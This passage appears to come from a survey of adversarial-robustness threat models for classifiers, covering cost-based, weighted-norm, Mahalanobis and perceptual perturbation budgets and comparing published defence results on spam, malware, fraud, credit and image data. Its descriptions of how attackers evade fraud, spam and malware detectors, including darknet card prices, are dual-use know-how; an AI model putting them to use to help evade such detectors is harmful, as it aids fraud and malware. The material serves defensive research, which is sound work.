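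A high success rate in this benchmark therefore does not show that a real applicant could fool the model. He and colleagues argue that success rates alone are not enough for tabular data and propose also measuring how many features an attack changes, how far it moves them, whether it alters sensitive features and whether the result is a statistical outlier. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) supports the concern about outliers, since the Adult records that FGSM altered visibly depart from the distribution of the real ones.

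An implausible record is a problem for the attacker only if someone checks for it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that "imperceptible" means anything for tabular data. They ask whether anyone would notice if a payment changed from $200 to $201, or came from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. A fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector instead of a $200 one has made an obvious change and earned ten times as much. Kireev et al. would limit what the attacker spends and count the risk of detection as an expected loss.

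### Separate limits for cheap and expensive features

Chen and colleagues applied this idea to tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees and are common in fraud and malware detection. Each tree asks a series of questions such as "is feature 3 below 0.5?". Chen and colleagues rate how costly each feature is to raise and, separately, how costly it is to lower, as negligible, low, medium or high. The attacker may then move feature j anywhere in the interval

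[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j],

where l_j and h_j are large for cheap changes and small for expensive ones. An L_∞ budget is the special case in which every l_j and h_j equals ε.

For each possible threshold, the training algorithm considers which data points an attacker could push across it, then chooses the threshold that works best in the approximate worst case. If the attacker can raise a feature by up to 0.12 but cannot lower it, they can push points between 0.38 and 0.5 across a threshold of 0.5, but cannot move any point above 0.5 back across it.

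Their main test used links posted on Twitter, from 186,526 malicious tweets and 236,146 harmless ones. Spammers reuse servers to save money, so one of the 25 features counts how many domains share the server behind a malicious page. A spammer can raise this count at almost no cost, but lowering it means renting more servers that tolerate criminal content.

To measure robustness, Chen and colleagues used an exact method, not a gradient attack, to find the lowest-cost evasion for each tested link. In the measure shown here, a unit of change counts as 1, 2 or 4 depending on whether its cost is rated negligible, low or medium, and the attacker cannot make high-cost changes at all.

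| Training | Accuracy | Harmless links flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| L_∞, ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| L_∞, ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-based, limits 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-based, limits 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

Their main result is the 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion in the fourth row. L_∞ training with a budget of 0.1 raised that cost 15.6-fold, but the resulting model flagged one in eight harmless links. Cost-based limits provide robustness with less loss of accuracy. The model in the last row is more accurate than the L_∞ model with a budget of 0.03, flags half as many harmless links and costs 30% more to evade.

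Some of that advantage may come from the training algorithm rather than the limits, because Chen and colleagues trained the L_∞ models with an earlier algorithm. When they compared the two algorithms on four other datasets, using a plain L_∞ limit for both, evading the new algorithm's models took a perturbation 1.25 times as large on average. Their spam comparison does not include a model trained with the new algorithm and a plain L_∞ limit, which would separate the two effects. Other researchers have since trained neural networks with unequal limits on malware, credit and spam data.

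### A budget in dollars

An attacker who faces a separate limit on each feature can use all of them at once. Kireev and colleagues object that real attackers pay for every change, so the total should matter. Their constraint is

c(x, x′) = c_1(x_1, x′_1) + … + c_n(x_n, x′_n) ≤ ε,

where c_i is the price of changing feature i from its old value to its new one, and ε is an amount of money. The price can be different for an increase and a decrease, and it works for categories as well as numbers.

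For a dataset of about 600,000 card payments, they assume that an attacker can fake the device type for $0.10, register an email address with a different provider for $0.20 and buy another type of payment card for $20, the approximate price on darknet markets. For a dataset of 300,000 home-loan applications, they assume that a new phone number costs $10, temporarily transferring a car into the applicant's name costs $100 and each extra dollar of income costs $1.

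They also drop the condition that the correct label must stay the same, because any affordable change that gets the attacker what they want is a threat. This makes little difference for fraudulent payments. Dropping the condition is harder to defend for loans, because an applicant whose income has really risen may be a better risk, and approving the loan may be correct.

The attack starts from the real record and changes one feature at a time, each time making the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per dollar. Kireev and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search for the cheapest evasion, and the median attack cost no more than the minimum. On the payment data, a budget of $10 (too little for a new card) fooled the classifiers on 45% of payments, averaged over three models, and a budget of $30 fooled them on 57%. The attack also succeeded more often and at a lower cost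 than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices.

A fixed budget still treats a $15 fraud and a $2,000 fraud alike, although nobody would buy a $20 card to steal $15. Kireev and colleagues therefore define a second attacker, who proceeds only if the gain minus the cost is at least a chosen profit τ. This gives each input x its own budget,

ε(x) = g(x) − τ,

where g(x) is the value of the payment or loan. If τ is $1,000,000, a loan of $1,200,000 has a budget of $200,000, and a loan of $300,000 has none because no attack on it could earn enough.

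To train a model against either attacker, the paper replaces the prices with simpler ones that PGD can handle. Changing a categorical feature costs the price of its cheapest change times half the L_1 change in its one-hot entries, so a complete change of category costs that price. A numerical feature has one price per unit for increases and another for decreases. The changes the attacker can afford then form an L_1 ball with a separate price for each dimension and direction. An ordinary L_1 budget is the special case in which all the prices are equal.

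A defender can also remove every feature that an attacker can change. On a third dataset, used to tell Twitter bots from human users, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so Kireev and colleagues did not train a defence there. On the payment data, it lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on the loan data from 68.0% to 55.6%, barely better than guessing.

On these two datasets, training against the fixed budget worked when the attacker had no more money than the defender had assumed. Against the profit-seeking attacker, it helped on the payment data but did little on the loan data, and the attacker made more profit against one model trained with a $4,000 budget than against an undefended model. Training with ε(x) worked better there. With τ at $1,000,000, it reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy, and it also gave some protection against the fixed-budget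 attacker.

These results depend on the prices. Kireev and colleagues say that a defender only needs a lower bound on each price, since a model that withstands a cheap attack also withstands an expensive one. But a bound that is far too low has the same effect as removing the features, and loses as much accuracy. Their prices come from hypothetical scenarios, and the ratings in the Twitter study come from expert judgement. Kireev and colleagues also count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which is a large part of why the average attack on the loan data earns between $400,000 and $600,000.

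## How can each dimension be given its own budget?

To give dimensions different budgets, the defender can weight the norm. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, multiply the perturbation by a matrix Ω before they measure it, and allow every δ with

‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε.

If Ω is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary L_p ball. If Ω is diagonal, with one weight per feature and zeros elsewhere, the attacker can change feature i by at most ε/Ω_ii, so a larger Ω_ii means a smaller limit. The linear classifier from earlier, with weights (3, 1), keeps its decision when the two limits are 0.1 and 0.7. Under L_∞, Ω = diag(10, 1.43) and ε = 1 give those limits. Under L_2, the same Ω and ε give an ellipse inside that rectangle, because the attacker must share the budget between the two features.

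A weighted norm, like every norm, gives δ and −δ the same size, so it cannot describe intervals with separate limits for increases and decreases, such as those Chen and colleagues used for spam links.

An Ω with nonzero entries off the diagonal limits combinations of features. The usual choice satisfies ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Under L_2, the size of a perturbation δ is then √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis distance. Xu and colleagues use this distance to rule out inputs that describe 18-year-old parents.

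In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, credit amount and repayment period have a correlation of 0.62. Raising both by one standard deviation has a Mahalanobis size of 1.11, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has a size of 2.29. A Mahalanobis budget of 1.5 therefore allows a loan to become one standard deviation larger and longer, but not one standard deviation larger and shorter.

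The Mahalanobis distance also stays the same when a feature changes units, such as from metres to centimetres, because Σ changes along with the data. But it makes the budget depend on the dataset, so two lenders with different customers would test the same model against different sets of allowed perturbations.

Erdemir and colleagues write Ω = Uᵀ where the formula should have U. These are equal if U is symmetric. With a triangular U, which is also common when factoring Σ⁻¹, the sizes in the credit example are 1.29 and 2.20, so the set has a slightly different shape.

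A mask forbids any change to some features. In the weighted norm, a forbidden feature needs an infinite weight, because a weight of 0 would let the attacker change it without limit. It is easier to multiply the perturbation by the limits, as Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) do in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*. They write the perturbed input as x + ε ⊙ v with ‖v‖_p ≤ 1, where ε is a list of limits and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a limit of 0 forbids the change. Erdemir and colleagues describe their mask as a diagonal matrix with zeros for the features the attacker cannot touch, so that matrix must also multiply the perturbation rather than weight the norm.

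### The same ball in other coordinates

If Ω is invertible, we can substitute v = Ωδ. The constraint becomes ‖v‖_p ≤ ε, an ordinary L_p ball, and the attacker recovers the perturbation as δ = Ω⁻¹v. Each of these non-uniform budgets is therefore a uniform budget on transformed data. A diagonal Ω changes the units of each feature, and a full matrix changes the coordinates.

Researchers often give each dimension its own budget without calling this a threat model. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), which identifies quantum devices from their measurements, lets an L_∞ attacker change each feature by up to ε times its standard deviation in the training set. This budget is uniform on the standardised features but not on the raw ones. For L_2 attacks, the paper multiplies ε by the length of the vector of standard deviations. This gives a single radius, so the L_2 attacker may change a steady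 feature as much as a variable one.

The dual-norm rule still applies, so the largest change an attacker can make to a linear score w·x is ε‖(Ω⁻¹)ᵀw‖_q. For the weights (3, 1) and limits of 0.1 and 0.7, the transformed weights are (0.3, 0.7), and their absolute values sum to 1.0, the same drop as before.

An attacker with a Mahalanobis budget of ε can change a linear score wᵀx by at most ε√(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance of the data. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses this expression for the worst-case attack on a linear classifier. The standard deviation of the score over the data is √(wᵀΣw), so a budget of 2 lets the attacker move the score by two standard deviations, whatever the weights are.

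### Projected gradient descent with unequal limits

The change of coordinates also gives an attack. PGD runs on v, where the set is an ordinary ball:

1. Start from a random v with ‖v‖_p ≤ ε, and set δ = Ω⁻¹v.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ, and convert it to the new coordinates: h = (Ω⁻¹)ᵀg.
3. Take a small step in v in the best direction for the norm, which is sign(h) for L_∞ and h/‖h‖_2 for L_2.
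4. Project v onto the ordinary L_p ball.
5. Set δ = Ω⁻¹v, return any illegal feature values to their range, and repeat from step 2.

Under L_∞ with a diagonal Ω, the attack clips the change in each feature at its own limit, ε/Ω_ii, and takes steps in proportion to the limits. Under a Mahalanobis budget, the step in the original features points along Σg instead of the gradient g. For example, if g is (3, 1) and the two features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.62, Σg is (3.62, 2.86). The attack raises the second feature almost as much as the first because the two usually rise together, even though the second feature's gradient is only a third as large.

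Step 5 needs care if Ω has entries off the diagonal, because correcting one feature can make the whole change less typical. In the credit example, raising both features by 1 has a size of 1.11. If the repayment period is already at its maximum and can't increase, the remaining change (1, 0) has a size of 1.27, which exceeds a budget of 1.2. Shrinking the whole perturbation until it fits the budget solves this and cannot push a legal value out of range.

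Erdemir and colleagues instead take the PGD step in the original features, along g. If ‖Ωδ‖_p then exceeds ε, they multiply δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖_p, which brings it back into the allowed set. They call this a projection, but it usually does not find the nearest allowed point.

Suppose two features have limits of 1 and 0.1 under L_2, so that Ω = diag(1, 10) and ε = 1, and a step lands on (1, 1). Rescaling gives (0.10, 0.10), while the nearest point in the set is (0.85, 0.05). Rescaling removes 90% of the change to the first feature because the second exceeds its limit.

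The nearest point on an ellipse has no simple closed formula, but it takes little work to find. *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2016) gives the solution for a diagonal Ω. If feature i has the limit d_i and the step has landed on δ, the nearest allowed point has the entries

d_i²δ_i / (d_i² + μ),

where μ is the one positive number that puts the result exactly on the boundary. In the example, μ is 0.18. For a full matrix, one first rotates to the axes of the ellipsoid, applies the formula there and rotates back. *Differential Dynamic Programming for the Optimal Control Problem* (2025) finds the multiplier with Newton's method. Under L_∞ with a diagonal Ω, clipping each feature is already the exact projection. Under L_∞ with a full matrix, the set is a slanted box, and finding the nearest point means solving a small optimisation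 problem at every step.

Under L_2, rescaling is the right projection if the step is also taken in the coordinates v, but not if the step is taken in the original features. If the gradient in the example stays at (1, 1), each round of stepping in the original features and rescaling turns the perturbation further towards the gradient, until it settles at (0.10, 0.10) and raises the loss by 0.20. PGD in v, or in the original features with the exact projection, reaches (0.995, 0.010) and raises the loss by 1.005.

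So wherever the loss is close to linear, Ω in this version of the attack affects the perturbation's length but hardly affects its direction. A deep network's gradient changes direction as the input moves, so the attack may do better on deep networks. Even so, a defender who trains with this attack prepares for a weaker attacker than the threat model describes. A mask avoids the problem because the attack then changes only the allowed features.

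### Where do the weights come from?

Researchers justify unequal limits on four different grounds.

| Ground | A feature gets a larger limit if | What the defender has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the data | it varies a lot in the data | the variances, or the full covariance matrix |
| The attacker's means | attackers can change it cheaply | prices or expert ratings |
| Human perception | people do not notice changes to it | a model of sight or hearing |
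| The correct answer | changing it leaves the true label alone | which features determine the label |

The spread of the data is the easiest basis for setting each dimension's budget, since the defender only needs the training set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to take the spread into account. In a model with normally distributed classes, it traces a classifier's vulnerability to the mismatch between the data's Mahalanobis distance and the attacker's L_2 distance. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, a difference of 0.02 between two classes can be very informative to a classifier, but an L_2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move that feature by 50 standard deviations.

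A limit measured in standard deviations would remove most of these adversarial examples without any change to the classifier. Whether such a limit is appropriate depends on the attacker. Erdemir and colleagues argue that an attacker wants the altered input to look like ordinary harmless traffic. Xu and colleagues add that if the original record is typical and the perturbation has a small Mahalanobis size, then by the triangle inequality the altered record is fairly typical too. But a spammer who can buy any number of followers doesn't have to stop at a common number, and we can't tell from the spread of the data what an attacker is able to do.

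Erdemir and colleagues also compared how realistic the perturbations were. Across 1,660 altered spam accounts, the squared Mahalanobis size averaged 1.28 for the non-uniform method and 2.1 for the uniform one. This is weak evidence that the non-uniform perturbations are more realistic, because the non-uniform method limits that quantity.

The prices of Kireev and colleagues are weights of the second kind, and so is a mask over the features an attacker can't change. Setting these weights requires research into the attacker, but it doesn't require assuming that the attacker wants to blend in.

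Weights based on perception can scale each pixel's limit with the variation around it, because noise is harder to see on a busy texture than on a smooth surface. Suppose the limit is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the neighbouring pixel values. In a patch of grass where that deviation is 0.1, the limit is 0.03, or about eight steps of an 8-bit file. In a clear sky where it is 0.005, the limit is less than half a step, so the attacker can't change the sky at all. An L_∞ budget of 8/255 would allow the same noise in both places.

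For speech, it is natural to set a budget for each frequency at each moment in time. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to decide what to discard. The defender can split a recording into short windows, work out how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would hear it, and use those thresholds as limits. The matrix Ω then converts the perturbation from sound samples to frequencies and divides the component at each frequency by its threshold.

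Such rules only approximate what people notice. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, people noticed changes around a cat's eyes much sooner than scattered changes, but a rule based on texture alone gives no extra protection to the places people look at first. Both kinds of threshold also depend on the input, so the defender has to compute a new Ω for every picture or recording.

### When the grounds disagree

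Erdemir and colleagues offer two sets of weights that give more important features larger limits, contrary to the fourth ground. One set uses each feature's correlation with the label. The other uses Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features according to how much each contributed.

Under the correlation rule, a feature with a correlation of 0.6 with the label gets a limit three times as large as a feature with a correlation of 0.2. A defender who wants every allowed perturbation to preserve the true label would instead give the more strongly correlated feature the smaller limit. In the task constructed by Tramèr and colleagues, the feature that determines the true label is perfectly correlated with it, so the rule would give that feature the largest limit.

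The correlation rule makes sense as a stress test because a linear classifier is most vulnerable when the largest perturbation limits fall on the largest weights. Training against an attacker with these limits teaches the model not to depend too heavily on any one feature.

The two rules conflict only for features that determine the label. A Twitter account's ratio of followers to accounts followed is a symptom of spamming, and a spammer who improves the ratio is still a spammer. A loan applicant's income partly determines whether the loan is a good risk, so a model trained to ignore a real rise in income may give the wrong answer. Both kinds of feature can correlate with the label, so a correlation coefficient alone doesn't show which kind a feature is.

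A budget based on the spread of the data can conflict with the correct label in the same way. Suppose two classes have averages of −1 and +1 on some feature, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The standard deviation of the pooled data is 1.12, so a Mahalanobis budget based on it gives the attacker more than twice as much room in the direction from one class to the other as a budget based on the spread within each class. Erdemir and colleagues also tried the covariance of the harmless class alone. They preferred it because it steers the perturbations towards harmless examples, a reason that concerns the attacker's aims rather than the label.

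### Does training with unequal limits help?

Erdemir and colleagues compared uniform and non-uniform adversarial training on three security tasks. For each task, they trained a four-layer fully connected network on standardised features. They used L_2 PGD to perturb only the class an attacker would want to disguise (malware, bad credit risks or spammers), and left 10% of those examples unaltered.

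To make the comparison fair, they chose each method's ε so that the training perturbations had about the same average L_2 size across methods. The budgets in the table are these average sizes. Each percentage is the share of altered malicious inputs that the network still caught. The non-uniform column gives the range over four sets of weights: the label correlations, the Shapley values, and the Mahalanobis distance with the pooled and the harmless-class covariance. For PDF files, they tested only the last of these.

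| Task | Budget | Ordinary training | Uniform | Non-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73.0% | 86.3% | 87.7–89.0% |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73.0% | 88.4% | 88.6–89.7% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit risk | 0.3 | 60.0% | 66.4% | 67.1–69.0% |
| Credit risk | 1 | 60.0% | 70.6% | 71.0–71.3% |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 65.0–69.4% |
| Twitter spam | 1 | 17.5% | 87.3% | 91.4–93.3% |

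The Windows task used EMBER, a public dataset with 2,381 features per program. The attacks, which came from a malware-evasion competition, add bytes to a program without changing what it does, for example by pasting in text from a Microsoft licence agreement. These additions affect only three groups of features, so Erdemir and colleagues also trained a network with a mask that allowed changes only to those groups. At a budget of 25, it caught 95.8% of the attacks, far more than any other network.

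The mask is the best case, because it requires the defender to know the attack in advance. Without that knowledge, the non-uniform networks were at most 2.7 points better than the uniform one. At a budget of 18, they were ahead by about half a point or less, which is within the variation between training runs. On one of the padding attacks, the network with ordinary training missed 35 files in 1,000, and most of the adversarially trained networks missed more.

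The most striking result is for malicious PDFs attacked with EvadeML, which changes the file itself by adding, removing and swapping objects. The non-uniform network missed 7.1% of the altered files and the uniform one missed 12.6%, while both kept about 98% accuracy on unaltered files. Still, the uniform budget closed more than nine tenths of the gap between ordinary training and the non-uniform network. The altered files came with a public dataset, so the attack was probably not adapted to either defence. These figures are for a budget of 1, at which both networks did best.

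The credit result is weak evidence. The test had only 155 altered applications, so a difference of two percentage points is about three applicants. The ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered applications was 69.7%, about what it would get by labeling everyone a good risk, since 70% of the people in the dataset are. Training with correlation weights had no consistent lead against the attack, LowProFool, even though LowProFool also weights features by their correlation with the output.

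In the Twitter experiment, the attack fits a simple local model to find which of 31 account features make a spammer look suspicious, then changes them. The non-uniform networks did better than the uniform one, with one exception. At a budget of 0.7, the network trained with the harmless-class covariance caught 89.1%, against 89.6% for the uniform network, which contradicts the claim by Erdemir and colleagues that their method did better at every budget.

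Erdemir and colleagues then used well-known attacks that ignore Ω, to see whether the advantage depended on the attack. They ran them on the spam task with a software library's default settings. These are the results at a training budget of 1, with the harmless-class covariance for the non-uniform network:

| Attack | Uniform | Non-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | 40.2% | 81.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 33.0% | 79.9% |
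| JSMA, which changes a few influential features | 52.9% | 72.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepFool | 53.2% | 88.8% |

These gaps are much wider than those in the first table, but the attacks were probably too weak to support a strong conclusion. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are minimum-norm attacks with no budget, so with enough steps they should disguise nearly every spammer. The 89% detection rate against DeepFool mostly shows that the attack stopped too early.

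*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) shows how much the length of an attack's search can matter on tabular data. Its attack combines a gradient attack with a search, and the networks initially resisted it on one dataset. More gradient steps made no difference, and a larger ε made little difference. Doubling the search to 200 iterations reduced the accuracy of two of the networks to below 40%, and at 1,000 iterations their accuracy fell to zero.

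Another problem with the FGSM rows is that, if FGSM used its usual L_∞ form, a budget of 0.5 on 31 features allows an L_2 size of up to 2.8, almost three times the training budget. Erdemir and colleagues also ran PGD on the same task with L_2 budgets of up to 0.7. Whenever the training budget was at least 0.5, the non-uniform network led the uniform one by less than five points. The lead was largest when the attack budget exceeded the training budget. When networks were trained at 0.3 and attacked at 0.5, the uniform network caught 30.5% of spammers and the non-uniform network caught 61.8%.

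Matching the budgets by average size probably explains part of that lead. A uniform attack that moves two inputs by 1 each has the same average as a non-uniform attack that moves them by 0.4 and 1.6, but the second network is trained on a longer perturbation. Erdemir and colleagues also trained a network whose perturbations had to satisfy both the non-uniform and the uniform limit. In the case above, it caught 47.9%, which preserved a little over half of the gain. They attribute the loss to the uniform limit weakening the effect of Ω, but the shorter perturbations would explain it equally well.

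Two defences can also be compared at equal accuracy on unaltered inputs, which is what a company would notice. At most budgets on the spam and PDF tasks, this would not put the non-uniform networks at a disadvantage, because they were usually about as accurate as the uniform ones. Erdemir and colleagues also proved guarantees for non-uniform sets that depend less on the strength of any attack.

### How good is uniform training as a default?

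Tanner and colleagues studied the question mathematically, for linear classifiers trained on normally distributed data with very many features and examples. They use one matrix for the attacker and another for the defender's training, so the two can differ. With enough data, adversarial training of any strength makes the same errors as ordinary training if all features are alike, so the choice of defence matters only when features differ.

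They then considered two groups of equally useful features, one easier to attack than the other, and gave the attacker a uniform L_2 budget. Moving more of the training budget to the fragile group reduced the errors an attacker could cause near the decision boundary but raised the error rate on unaltered inputs, so the total error sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Uniform training did well because the fragile features already respond to it most, while the robust ones have more margin than they need.

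Tanner and colleagues found two defences effective on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. One was uniform, and the other gave larger limits to the directions in which the data vary least, whereas a Mahalanobis budget gives those directions the smallest limits. These results make it hard to recommend weights based on the spread of the data without knowing the attacker. They don't contradict Erdemir and colleagues, since a uniform attacker and a malware author who blends in with harmless files call for different defences.

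They also found that a large enough training budget can neutralise attacks along directions unrelated to the label without reducing accuracy. Along directions that determine the label, a larger budget reduces accuracy, and some intermediate budget is best.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied unequal limits to images in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*. In a small initial experiment on CIFAR-10, they divided each picture into quarters and trained with a limit of 6/255 on one quarter and 12/255 on the others. Moving the smaller limit from the bottom right to the top left kept the total budget the same but raised accuracy on unaltered images from 76.8% to 78.0%, and accuracy under PGD from 46.8% to 47.7%.

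Their full method, PART, first trains the network normally against an L_∞ attacker for 20 epochs. It then uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that influence a network's decision. Pixels in the important regions keep the limit of 8/255, and all others get 7/255. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this training helps against the usual attacker, which can change every pixel by up to 8/255.

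| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images, uniform | Unaltered images, PART | AutoAttack, uniform | AutoAttack, PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.6% | 83.4% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| TRADES | 78.2% | 79.4% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| MART | 76.8% | 78.7% | 45.1% | 45.2% |

TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training with modified losses. Results on two other image datasets were similar. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by about 1 to 2.4 points, and robust accuracy rose by less than one point. PART also kept a lead of at most 0.6 points against a PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues designed with knowledge of PART.

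Some of the gain in accuracy on unaltered images may come from the smaller total budget, since a network trained at 7.5/255 in every dimension should also do better on them than one trained at 8/255. The main comparison does not include such a network. The smaller budget does not as easily explain the robust accuracy, which did not fall even though a weaker training attack should lower it.

PART's weights, like Shapley values, come from the model and not from human vision. The heat map tends to mark the object in the picture, so the object gets the larger limit, although changes to the object are the most likely to alter what people see. This conflict hardly matters with limits of 7/255 and 8/255, but it would matter more with a wider gap. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the smaller limit further, to as low as 4/255, improved accuracy on unaltered images and slightly reduced robustness.

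## Can the limit depend on the input and on the direction of change?

Brightening a short row of pixels to the left of the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7. Darkening the same pixels in a 7 turns it into a 1, while brightening them a little leaves it a 7. A good limit would stop an attacker from brightening those pixels in the 1 and from darkening them in the 7. A norm that uses the same weights for every image can limit changes to those pixels only by limiting them in every image and in both directions. A defender can compute new weights for each image, as with limits based on texture, but with any weights, a norm assigns the same size to a change δ and its opposite −δ.

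Some threat models get around this by allowing large changes, but only of one kind. Spatial threat models let the attacker shift pixels slightly instead of changing their values. A Wasserstein threat model limits the amount of brightness moved times the distance it moves, so shifting a fence of black and white bars by one pixel uses little of the budget. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, apply one function to the colour of every pixel, so all pixels with the same shade of red must turn into the same new colour. They limit how far any colour can move and make similar colours move in similar ways. They also prove that adding a small L_∞ change allows images that neither limit allows alone. For example, if the function can brighten an image by up to 10% and the L_∞ budget is 0.03, two pixel values of 0.8 can become 0.91 and 0.85. Both changes exceed the L_∞ budget,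 and no single function can turn equal values into different ones. On CIFAR-10, the recolouring attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 3.0%, and combining it with other attacks cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 3.6%.

### Distances measured by a neural network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a single limit that covers every change people can't see. They approximated human perception with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance computed with an image classifier:

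1. Run both images through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each position in each layer, rescale the values so that their L_2 size is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the values into one long list φ(x) per image, and take the L_2 distance between the two lists.

The perturbation set contains every δ with ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖_2 ≤ ε. For a very small δ, φ(x + δ) − φ(x) is close to Jδ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ at x. The limit is then almost a weighted norm with Ω = J, but J changes from image to image. For larger perturbations the approximation becomes inaccurate, and x + δ and x − δ can be at different distances from x, as measured by φ.

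This set is harder to search than an L_p ball because it is not convex, so a straight line between two allowed perturbations can leave it. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks. Perceptual PGD takes the best step under the limit ‖Jδ‖_2 ≤ η, where η is the step size. That step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss, much as the best step under a Mahalanobis budget points along Σg. JᵀJ is too large to invert, so they approximate both the step and the projection. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) skips the projection during its search. It maximizes the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, minus a penalty proportional to how far the distance exceeds ε.

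To check LPIPS distance against human vision, they showed people on a crowdsourcing site an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference, using the best network, AlexNet. L_2 distance did worse than even an untrained network. The 0.94 is a correlation between averages, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to a particular image.

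Networks were then trained on perturbations from a faster version of LPA. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column counts only images classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L_∞, 8/255 | L_2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L_2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
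| The worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| LPIPS, measured with the network in training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| LPIPS, measured with AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Training with LPIPS worked best against all four attacks together, although the networks had not trained on any of them, and it took about a quarter as long as training on all four. But under L_∞ attacks, these networks were about 20 points less accurate than a network trained against L_∞, and the AlexNet version was also 15 points less accurate on unaltered images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with a JPEG-based attack added, the best LPIPS network scored 32.5% against all five attacks and the best other network scored 12.3%. LPA itself cut the accuracy of the most robust network to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet.

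The main objection to learned distances is that they are computed by neural networks, which can be attacked too, and Muthukumar and colleagues cite several papers describing such attacks. An error in the distance can put clearly visible changes inside the set and leave invisible ones out, and an attacker who follows gradients through the distance network is likely to find those errors. The human study partly answers this objection because it included images made by Perceptual PGD and LPA, but a stronger attack might still find changes that people see and AlexNet misses. Measuring the distance with the network being trained adds another risk, since training can then lower the loss by altering which changes count as small. It therefore matters that Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed AlexNet to measure distance when they tested every network.

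DreamSim is a newer distance learned from human judgements. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that earlier distances compare low-level colours and textures and miss differences in layout, pose and meaning. They showed people a synthetic reference image and two variations, and asked which was more similar to the reference. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), training used about 20,000 such triplets, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the vectors the model computes for the two images.

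Two images can look different and still have the same label, however. The benchmark of Fu and colleagues includes differences in pose, perspective and the number of items, but a photograph of two dogs has the same label as a photograph of three. A threat model based on DreamSim may therefore exclude changes that a classifier should ignore.

### Measuring how far a change goes towards another class

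Muthukumar and colleagues based their threat model, Projected Displacement (PD), on the correct label instead of on what people notice. They call a direction u, a vector of Euclidean length 1, unsafe at x if moving from x along u can reach a valid input with a different true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance one can travel along u before the label changes. The exact threat of a perturbation is

d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(u·δ, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

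The product u·δ measures how far δ goes in the direction u, so the threat of δ is the largest fraction of the distance to a label change that it covers in any unsafe direction. If δ points away from every unsafe direction, its threat is 0.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, both 0.5, and its true label changes when the first value exceeds 0.8.

| Perturbation | Threat | True label afterwards |
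|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0) | 0.5 | same |
| (0.4, 0) | 1.33 | different |
| (−0.4, 0) | 0 | same |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.5 | same |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 1.08 | same |

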